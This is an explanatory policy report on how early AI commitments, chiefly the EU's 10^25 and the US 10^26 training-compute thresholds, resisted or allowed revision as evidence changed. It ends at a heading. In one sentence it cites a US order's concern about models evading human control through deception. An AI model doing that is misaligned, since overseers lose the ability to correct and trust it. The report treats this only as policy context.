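# How early policy commitments on AI constrained later updating on new evidence

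## What it means for an early commitment to block or allow revision

Between 2023 and 2025, governments, AI companies and advocacy groups took public positions on how to handle advanced AI. The European Union and the United States wrote rules for AI models above a certain size. Some companies promised to hold back models that proved dangerous, and some promised to keep publishing their models for anyone to download. Campaigners called for licences or for a pause in development. Many of these positions concerned models that nobody had built yet, and the people who took them had little evidence about what those models could do.

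An early commitment is a public position, promise or legal rule adopted before there is enough evidence to judge it. Updating means changing a position because new evidence bears on the reasons for it. A company that drops a promise because a rival has overtaken it has changed its position without updating, unless the rival's success also showed that the promise rested on a mistake. People can therefore err by keeping a commitment after the reasons for it no longer hold, or by abandoning it when it becomes hard to keep even though the reasons still hold.

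### The terms of the dispute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, which allows the developer to watch for misuse and to alter or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can study it, adapt it and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. A developer who withholds weights can still release them later, but cannot recall the copies after a release.

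Training compute is the usual measure of a model's size for legal purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines it as the total number of operations needed to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform per second. In the paper's example, an NVIDIA A100 processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

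For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and roughly four more when the training process works out how to correct that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. About 32,000 A100s could do that in a week at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

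A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and the US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26. The model in the example would fall below the European threshold, but doubling its training data would put it above. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts, the calculation costs little, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and it has become a poorer guide to capability since they wrote. They advised using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and generally not using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

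Two facts in their paper show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. They put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold gap closes in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold soon covers a very different set of models. They also recommended counting only the main training run and leaving out later fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That reason was sound in 2024, but it would no longer hold if developers began to use much more compute in the later stages.

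A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a person without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. It is closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but testers need a working model before they can measure it, and they may disagree about what the measurements mean. In an if-then commitment, a developer commits to apply stated safeguards, or halt, if a model reaches a stated capability. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking capabilities to safeguards in this way. The format is useful when little is known, because people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. It also postpones the argument until someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

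### Why commit before the evidence is in

The best-known argument against waiting to regulate a technology comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue.

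For AI, the dilemma is a reason to act early wherever a step is hard to undo, and releasing model weights is the clearest example. But the dilemma applies to rules as well as technologies. Rules are also made when little is known, and then companies hire staff to comply with them and competitors plan around them. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct. Heim and Koessler similarly advise that a regulator may impose precautionary safeguards based on a compute figure alone, as long as the safeguards can be removed if they prove unnecessary.

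Other commitments are meant to bind the people who make them. A company may foresee that it will have a valuable model with doubtful safeguards, and that its managers will then find persuasive reasons to sell it. A public promise made in advance makes it harder for them to do so. Similarly, governments write rules into statute so that the next minister cannot waive them.

A company may also make a commitment in the hope of setting a norm. If it holds back alone, it may lose customers to less careful rivals. It loses less if its promise persuades those rivals to make the same one, or gives legislators a text to copy. Others will follow only if they expect the company to keep its promise, so it has reason to make that promise look firm.

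Commitments are sometimes meant to resist change, so it would be wrong to count every unchanged position as a failure to learn or every revision as a success. A promise to halt gives little protection if whoever made it can withdraw it as soon as keeping it costs money. But the same firmness also makes the promise hard to revise when the evidence really has changed. An ideal commitment would allow revision in response to new evidence but not temptation, and the people who draft commitments must provide for this without knowing what either will look like.

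### Four ways a commitment can hamper updating

Legal procedure can make change slow. The EU's 10^25 figure, for example, is set in a regulation, and to change it the European Commission needs a delegated act, which is a measure that changes specified parts of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Slowness also protects a rule from short-lived shifts in opinion. By contrast, the next president can revoke a US executive order in a day.

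If a company rewrites the conditions under which it promised to stop, critics will accuse it of breaking its word, however good its reasons. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) suggests that audiences do punish retreat. In one experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose product was 90 per cent finished when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive higher for integrity if he or she finished the product than if he or she abandoned it, while ratings of ability differed little. In a second experiment, 602 observers could send money to someone who had faced the same decision, and they sent 29 per cent more to those who had persisted. The penalty for changing course therefore seems real, at least among strangers in an online game. But the study found no sign that people persist because others are watching, since making participants' own decisions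 visible had no detectable effect on how many persisted. Politicians and executives, who face the same audience for years, may be more sensitive to being watched.

Investments and coalitions can form around a position. Once start-ups have built products on downloadable models, they have a stake in keeping those models legal and will lobby for it. This is Collingridge's second problem again, applied to a policy instead of a technology. Campaign groups that raise money and recruit members by demanding restrictions also acquire a stake in that demand.

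The fourth obstacle is that the consequences attached to a finding can create pressure not to make it, before anyone has considered changing the position. If a test result would oblige a company to stop selling its best model, the people who run the test have a reason to call the result inconclusive. This can happen without anyone lying, because evaluating dangerous capabilities involves many judgements, such as how hard to push the model and how much help a novice must get before it counts, and evaluators can lean slightly towards the convenient answer in each. If-then commitments are especially vulnerable to this pressure because they tie a costly action to a measurement that the company often makes itself. The written commitment may then stay the same while the evidence that should trigger it never appears.

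### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have proposed that rigidity can also come from within the decision-maker, through escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a chosen course despite signs that it is failing. In the classic demonstration, which Barry Staw published in 1976, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois played a financial officer of a struggling company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would receive 10 million dollars of research money, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions as they liked. Half saw results in which the division that got the first sum had recovered, and half saw results in which it had declined further while the other improved.

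*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among the students who had made the first choice, those who got bad news put 64.8 per cent of the new money into the same division, compared with 46.0 per cent for those who got good news. Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people spend more to show that they were right in the first place.

The result has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the students had too little information to make a sound economic choice, so either investment was defensible. When they moved the task to advertising and product design, with 365 participants, escalation did not appear in five of seven comparisons. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility.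 Their participants put more money into the division that was doing better. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry for Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists that failure and a 2022 replication with mixed results.

The most informative test is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication with 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants who had made the first choice themselves gave the division chosen earlier an average of $11.49 million after good results and $8.41 million after bad ones. Those who had inherited the choice gave $9.02 million and $6.99 million. People gave more when they were responsible for the earlier decision, as Staw had found. But they gave less after bad results, which is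 the reverse of Staw's finding and roughly what one would hope for.

If this carries over to policy, the person who first took a position will hold on to it somewhat longer than a successor would, but will still respond to evidence against it. The effect is modest, and it was measured in a single session with hypothetical money, where participants had no elections or markets at stake. When a position on AI stayed fixed for years, procedure and interests are therefore worth examining before psychology, and they also leave more documents to examine.

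### What to ask of each case

The same five questions apply to every case:

- What did the people who took the position believe, and on what evidence?
- What did anyone learn later that bears on those beliefs?
- Did the position move, and when?
- What drove the move, or prevented it: evidence, competition, politics or procedure?
- What rule governed change? Some commitments contain an escape clause, which states in advance when their authors may loosen them, or a review clause, which requires a fresh look at a set time or after a set event. Others have neither.

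A compute threshold that has not changed may have been neglected, or the reasons to raise it and lower it may roughly cancel out. Heim and Koessler list reasons to lower a threshold over time, mainly that better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less compute. They also list reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers pose limited risks.

The fourth question, whether a company revised its commitment because of new evidence or commercial pressure, is the hardest, and timing alone cannot answer it. Suppose a study in January finds that a danger is smaller than people had feared, a rival launches a strong product in February, and a company loosens its safety promise in March. The dates fit a response to the study and a response to the rival equally well. It helps to know whether the study addresses the company's original reason for the promise, and whether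 the company had said beforehand what would change its mind. It helps even more if others with different interests saw the same evidence and changed their positions in the same way. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company under commercial pressure has good reason to cite research. Often the record supports only a judgement that one motive mattered more than the other.

Famous cases are also not a random sample. People remember commitments made by large companies and governments, especially those that ended in a public quarrel. A promise that a company quietly kept, or a technical threshold that officials adjusted without complaint, rarely makes the news. Eight well-known cases can show how a commitment blocked or allowed revision, but not how often early commitments fail.

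## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute threshold

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The Act would impose strict duties on software that ranks job applicants and almost none on spam filters, regardless of the underlying technology. The models behind ChatGPT did not fit this approach, because one model can rank applicants, write software and answer questions about chemistry. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models during negotiations on the Act, and used training compute to identify the most powerful ones. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a final agreement in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

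### How a number becomes a legal status

*Article 51* of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because regulators cannot easily establish this for a new model, the article presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. Most of the later dispute arises because this number is fixed while the most advanced models keep changing.

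The Act does not explain how lawmakers arrived at the figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues think lawmakers probably wanted to capture models at least as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not state the Commission's position.

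A rough calculation supports their reading. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieve. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100 chips to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Large runs usually last two to four months, at 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed. These ranges give between 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 90-day run at 40 per cent gives about 2.4 × 10^25. The threshold was therefore close to the training compute of the best model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a run at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, which was beyond most companies and universities.

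Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained the model. If the model is above the threshold, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

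Developers of free and open-source models get relief from the documentation duty, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that this relief does not extend to models with systemic risk. An open-weight developer above the threshold therefore has the same duties as any other. By the estimates in Erben and colleagues' study, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, having taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

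### Exceptions in both directions

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs in detail, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know that it will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the main run starts. The notification can therefore be due before the model exists.

The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Showing that safeguards control a risk is not enough. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the criteria leave the Commission wide discretion. Before training, the provider would have to show that an untested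 model will not develop certain abilities, and it could do no more than compare the planned model with existing ones.

The relative definition ought to help providers of middling models. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind the leaders, its provider should be able to point out that it does not match "the most advanced models". If the Commission accepted such arguments readily, this procedure could achieve much of what raising the threshold would, one model at a time. But each provider would have to prepare a case, and the Commission's staff would have to examine it.

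The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's guidance lists evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The Commission can therefore classify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but only after someone identifies it.

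### The steps for changing the number

The drafters expected the figure to age. A recital in the Act's preamble calls it an initial threshold and says that it should change over time as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the job. Article 97, which an amending law of July 2026 restated in part, sets out most of the procedure. In order, the steps are:

1. The Commission concludes that a change is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.
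2. It drafts a delegated act and consults experts from the member states.
3. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
4. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. They can block the act but cannot rewrite it.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both say in advance that they will not object.

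The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either can also revoke it at any time.

This is quick by the standards of European lawmaking. The Commission needed to notify its act by early May 2026 to have a new figure in force when enforcement began on 2 August, or by early February if the Parliament or the Council wanted the extra three months. The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary", and the article sets no date by which it must decide whether one is needed.

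The Commission has moved faster with a number that it controls alone. Its July 2025 guidelines use a much lower compute figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The draft suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final version. After a single consultation, the Commission raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23.

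### How far the frontier has moved

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to the data that Erben and colleagues use. If the largest training run used exactly 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, three years of growth would bring the largest run to 64 times the fixed threshold at the fourfold rate, or 125 times at the fivefold rate.

The threshold could instead be relative, for example one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The table compares fixed and relative thresholds under fourfold growth.

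| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of the fixed 10^25 threshold | One tenth of the largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 |
| December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| December 2026 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 64 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The relative threshold would have been stricter than the fixed one at first. The two would have crossed after about twenty months, in August 2025, the month the duties began to apply. From then on, the fixed threshold covers more models, including some trained with a small fraction of the compute used for the leading models.

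Forecasts of how many models would exceed the threshold have varied widely. In 2024 the Commission wrote of a handful of companies. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but even the lowest estimate exceeds the 10 to 20 models they think a regulator should examine. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). His report suggests the higher projections were too high, though the count had still grown well beyond what lawmakers had in mind.

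### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Although growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, better algorithms favor lowering it. Erben and colleagues draw on an analysis of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. If that trend continued after 2023, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years, so an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026.

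A fixed threshold can therefore catch many models that are far from the frontier and still miss new models with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023. However, the efficiency estimate is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to dangerous skills. Erben and colleagues also point out that testing efficiency at the largest scale is too expensive for outsiders.

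Another change came in late 2024 with models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This approach, called inference scaling, improves answers with more computation when people use the model. That computation does not count toward the threshold, because the Act counts computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment.

Extra compute at inference can replace some training compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that about 15 times more compute during play could make up for 10 times less in training. Snell, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested language models on mathematics. With the same total compute, a small model that used more inference compute on each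 problem could beat a model 14 times larger, provided the small model already had some success on problems of that kind. On the hardest problems, more training worked better.

If the trade-off measured in Hex applied, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, could match one trained with 9 × 10^25 by using 15 times as much computation per answer. The rate for a board game is unlikely to hold for a general-purpose model. But the experiments show that models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability, depending on how much computation they use per answer. They also show that this computation can replace training compute only up to a point, so training compute remains informative.

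Developers have also begun to devote more compute to the later stages of training than the 1 per cent or so that was usual when Heim and Koessler wrote. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. This compute counts towards the threshold, but it improves ability at a different rate from compute used in the main run. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

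They described two developments that could make their approach fail. First, companies might stop training larger base models and improve existing ones using little compute, so training compute would no longer give warning of new abilities. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Second, algorithms might improve faster than compute grows. The threshold would then have to be lowered, which would bring many older models under the rules. They considered this the more pressing worry.

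### What the Joint Research Centre study recommended

Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure American rules had adopted. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.

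Reviewing the threshold matters more than the number chosen, because a threshold meant to follow the frontier has to keep rising. In the table, the largest training run passes 10^26 FLOP in August 2025 and exceeds 6 × 10^26 by December 2026.

Erben and colleagues considered a formula that would adjust the threshold without any review. But a company starting a long training run could not know where the threshold would be when the run ended. The leading laboratories could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. And if one company trained a model ten times larger than any other, all its rivals would immediately drop below the threshold, even though their models were just as capable as before. Using the trend across several frontier models would reduce this last problem. Erben and colleagues tentatively preferred a permanent expert body that monitors the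 technology and adjusts the threshold by judgement.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should rise with the frontier if regulators want an early look at the most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if they want to examine every model with a particular dangerous capability. The Act's definition of high impact capabilities fits the first purpose, which the experts who drafted the code of practice's chapter on safety also favoured. In a statement attached to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have duties under the chapter. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and that the chapter was not written for so many providers.

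The case for a 10^26 threshold rests partly on the regulator's limited capacity rather than on the danger models pose. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100. Whether the existing threshold covers too many models therefore depends on budgets as well as technology, and the Commission could respond by hiring more staff to examine them.

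### Requests for a change, and the Commission's response

Pressure to update the threshold began before the duties applied. By February 2025, LexisNexis' legal news summary *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had described it as undermined by efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had helped lead work on the code, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September about updating the threshold, and preferred to keep the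 subject separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

In an internal document from February 2026, the Commission postponed the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. If both accounts are right, the Commission intended to review the threshold while postponing work on the criteria that could supplement it.

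By April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and national governments had urged it to. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the Commission published, still gives 10^25. Enforcement began six days later with the 2023 figure, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it since. If the Commission notified one in December 2026, the new figure would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

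The usual explanations for rigidity do not fit well. The procedure for changing the threshold is short, and the Commission can start it alone. Lobbying to keep the old number also seems an unlikely explanation, since the governments and experts on record wanted to revise it. Their agreement is more informative because their reasons differed. France and Germany hoped to spare local firms, while the experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the duties concentrated on the most capable models.

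The lack of a deadline probably explains much of the delay. Article 51(3) never requires the Commission to declare whether the threshold is still right, so the Commission could postpone the question while it wrote guidelines and prepared for enforcement. Uncertainty about the answer may also have contributed. Raising the figure to 10^26 in 2025 would have exempted some models just as inference scaling was making training compute a less reliable guide to ability. The Commission has not published an argument for keeping 10^25, so it is unclear whether it deliberately kept the figure or simply did not get round to deciding.

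### The case for leaving it alone

A stable threshold has advantages. Companies plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a training run begins, and the run typically takes another 2 to 6 months. A threshold revised every six months could change a model's legal status between the first chip order and the model's release. Lawyers, investors and cloud providers would also have to track the changes.

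Compute also still lets regulators screen models before training with little effort, which is why Heim and Koessler valued it. Regulators can estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware, and Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. They consider compute the best proxy available before training, and they note that it need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models that the proxy misses.

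Missing a dangerous model can also do more harm than covering a model unnecessarily. A provider that the threshold catches unnecessarily has to write reports and run tests, but it can still sell its model. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, there might be no examination until harm has occurred. A cautious regulator could reasonably accept a long list of covered models and ask little of the least capable ones. The experts who drafted the safety chapter made a similar suggestion when they proposed that the Commission publish enforcement priorities limited to risks at the frontier.

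Critics object to using training compute as the measure as much as to the level of the threshold. CERRE calls the use of one-dimensional thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should treat products alike if they do the same thing, however they are made. A compute threshold favours methods that use little training compute, even when the resulting model is equally capable. People may also disagree about how to count compute. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one system, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component for simplicity, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

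Companies need to know the future threshold more than they need it to stay the same, which weakens the argument from legal certainty for keeping the threshold fixed. The study suggests that regulators publish a projected range for later thresholds, based on the growth of training compute, and depart from it only after a technological surprise, much as central banks give guidance about interest rates. Companies could then plan ahead, and the threshold would not become obsolete.

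### The deadlines that did move

Other parts of the AI Act proved easier to change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, the starting date moved sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those used as safety components in regulated products, it moved a year, to 2 August 2028.

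The Commission could not make this change by delegated act. It proposed a new regulation in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council had to agree on the text. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the sensitive uses. The full legislative process took about eight months, not much longer than a delegated act can take if the Parliament or the Council uses the whole objection period.

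The Omnibus did not change Article 51 or the duties that follow from it. Lawmakers did reopen Article 97, which governs delegated acts, to add new powers. They restated the Commission's existing power to amend the threshold, with the same starting date of 1 August 2024, but did not change the threshold itself. This fits the Commission's reported wish to keep the two subjects separate.

According to the regulation's preamble, the dates were changed mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and testing arrangements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared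 only in October 2026.

Both deadlines had passed before the Commission proposed a delay, so the problem was not a pretext. The original timetable assumed that standards would exist when the duties began. Lawmakers changed the timetable when that assumption failed, which counts as updating. But the evidence concerned whether companies could comply on time, and did not show that AI in recruitment was safer than lawmakers had thought in 2024.

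Politics also shaped the package. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, notes the language of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness that surrounded it. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. Late standards do not explain why the regulation also weakened companies' duty to train their staff in the use of AI. The preamble justifies that change by citing the experience of stakeholders and the burden on smaller firms, so at least part of the evidence came from interested parties. But the same regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after such tools had spread, so business pressure was probably not the only influence.

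The delay to the high-risk rules therefore seems to owe more to missed preparations than to lobbying, though lobbying may have influenced how much relief companies received. Lawmakers also faced a deadline, because the duties would otherwise have taken effect on 2 August 2026 without the standards that companies needed. The compute threshold created no such urgency, because an outdated number could stay in force. Lawmakers can set deadlines for delegated acts, as they did in the Digital Omnibus, which requires the Commission to adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that limit overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law. There is still no deadline for amending the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission is to do "when necessary".

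## The 10^26 threshold in United States federal and state rules

American officials chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, higher than the European one, and used it more often. Between 2023 and 2026 it appeared in an executive order, a proposed reporting rule, an export control, a vetoed California bill and two state laws. The procedures for revising the number differed widely, but it hardly changed.

### A temporary figure

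President Joe Biden introduced the threshold on 30 October 2023 in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly as models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

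Nobody could tell in advance which models would have these abilities, so training compute served as a stand-in. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days.

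The duties were light. A company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected its model's weights and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train or release a model. The threshold was also high, at roughly four times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

The order required the Secretary to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the conditions for reporting. This was firmer than the European Commission's duty to act "when necessary", though it also lacked a date.

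### What the Commerce Department did with its power

The department began collecting information before it reconsidered the threshold. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies that appeared to be developing such models. In September, it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. Companies would have had to report any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days.

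The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models and counted later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, towards that threshold. In the definition of a large cluster, it raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. It expected more companies to exceed the thresholds over time, and thought that updating them might limit the number. There was little reason to raise the model threshold in 2024, because it still covered only the companies officials had in mind. The case for lowering it was just emerging, with OpenAI releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model, the day after the proposal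 appeared.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November, and the department never completed it.

### An export control that could adjust itself

In January 2025, five days before the change of government, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a second rule that used the figure. The AI Diffusion Rule limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explains that the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and set the baseline at 10^26.

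This threshold could rise without any official decision. The rule exempted open-weight models, and according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* it also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model already published. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the compute used for the most advanced published open-weight model

If a developer published an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could export closed models trained with up to that much compute without a licence. The rationale is that a licence achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally good model for free. But the formula treats models trained with equal compute as equally capable, so one large, inefficient open-weight model could have exempted many better closed models from the licence requirement.

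The mechanism was never really tested. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the Diffusion Rule, which contains the 10^26 figure, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect.

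### Why the order fell

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once, on subjects from climate finance to the Supreme Court. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". It gives no reason specific to AI and does not mention compute.

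The timing also makes it less likely that new evidence led to the order's repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, calling it a hindrance to innovation. That was two months before o1-preview and six months before DeepSeek-R1, the models that did most to weaken the link between training compute and ability.

The change of government explains the order's revocation much better than anything learned about thresholds. If officials had only doubted the threshold, they could have changed it, because the order let the Secretary of Commerce replace compute with some other condition without the President's involvement. Revocation also removed the reporting duty and the ability-based definition, neither of which depended on 10^26 being the right number.

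### California's first attempt

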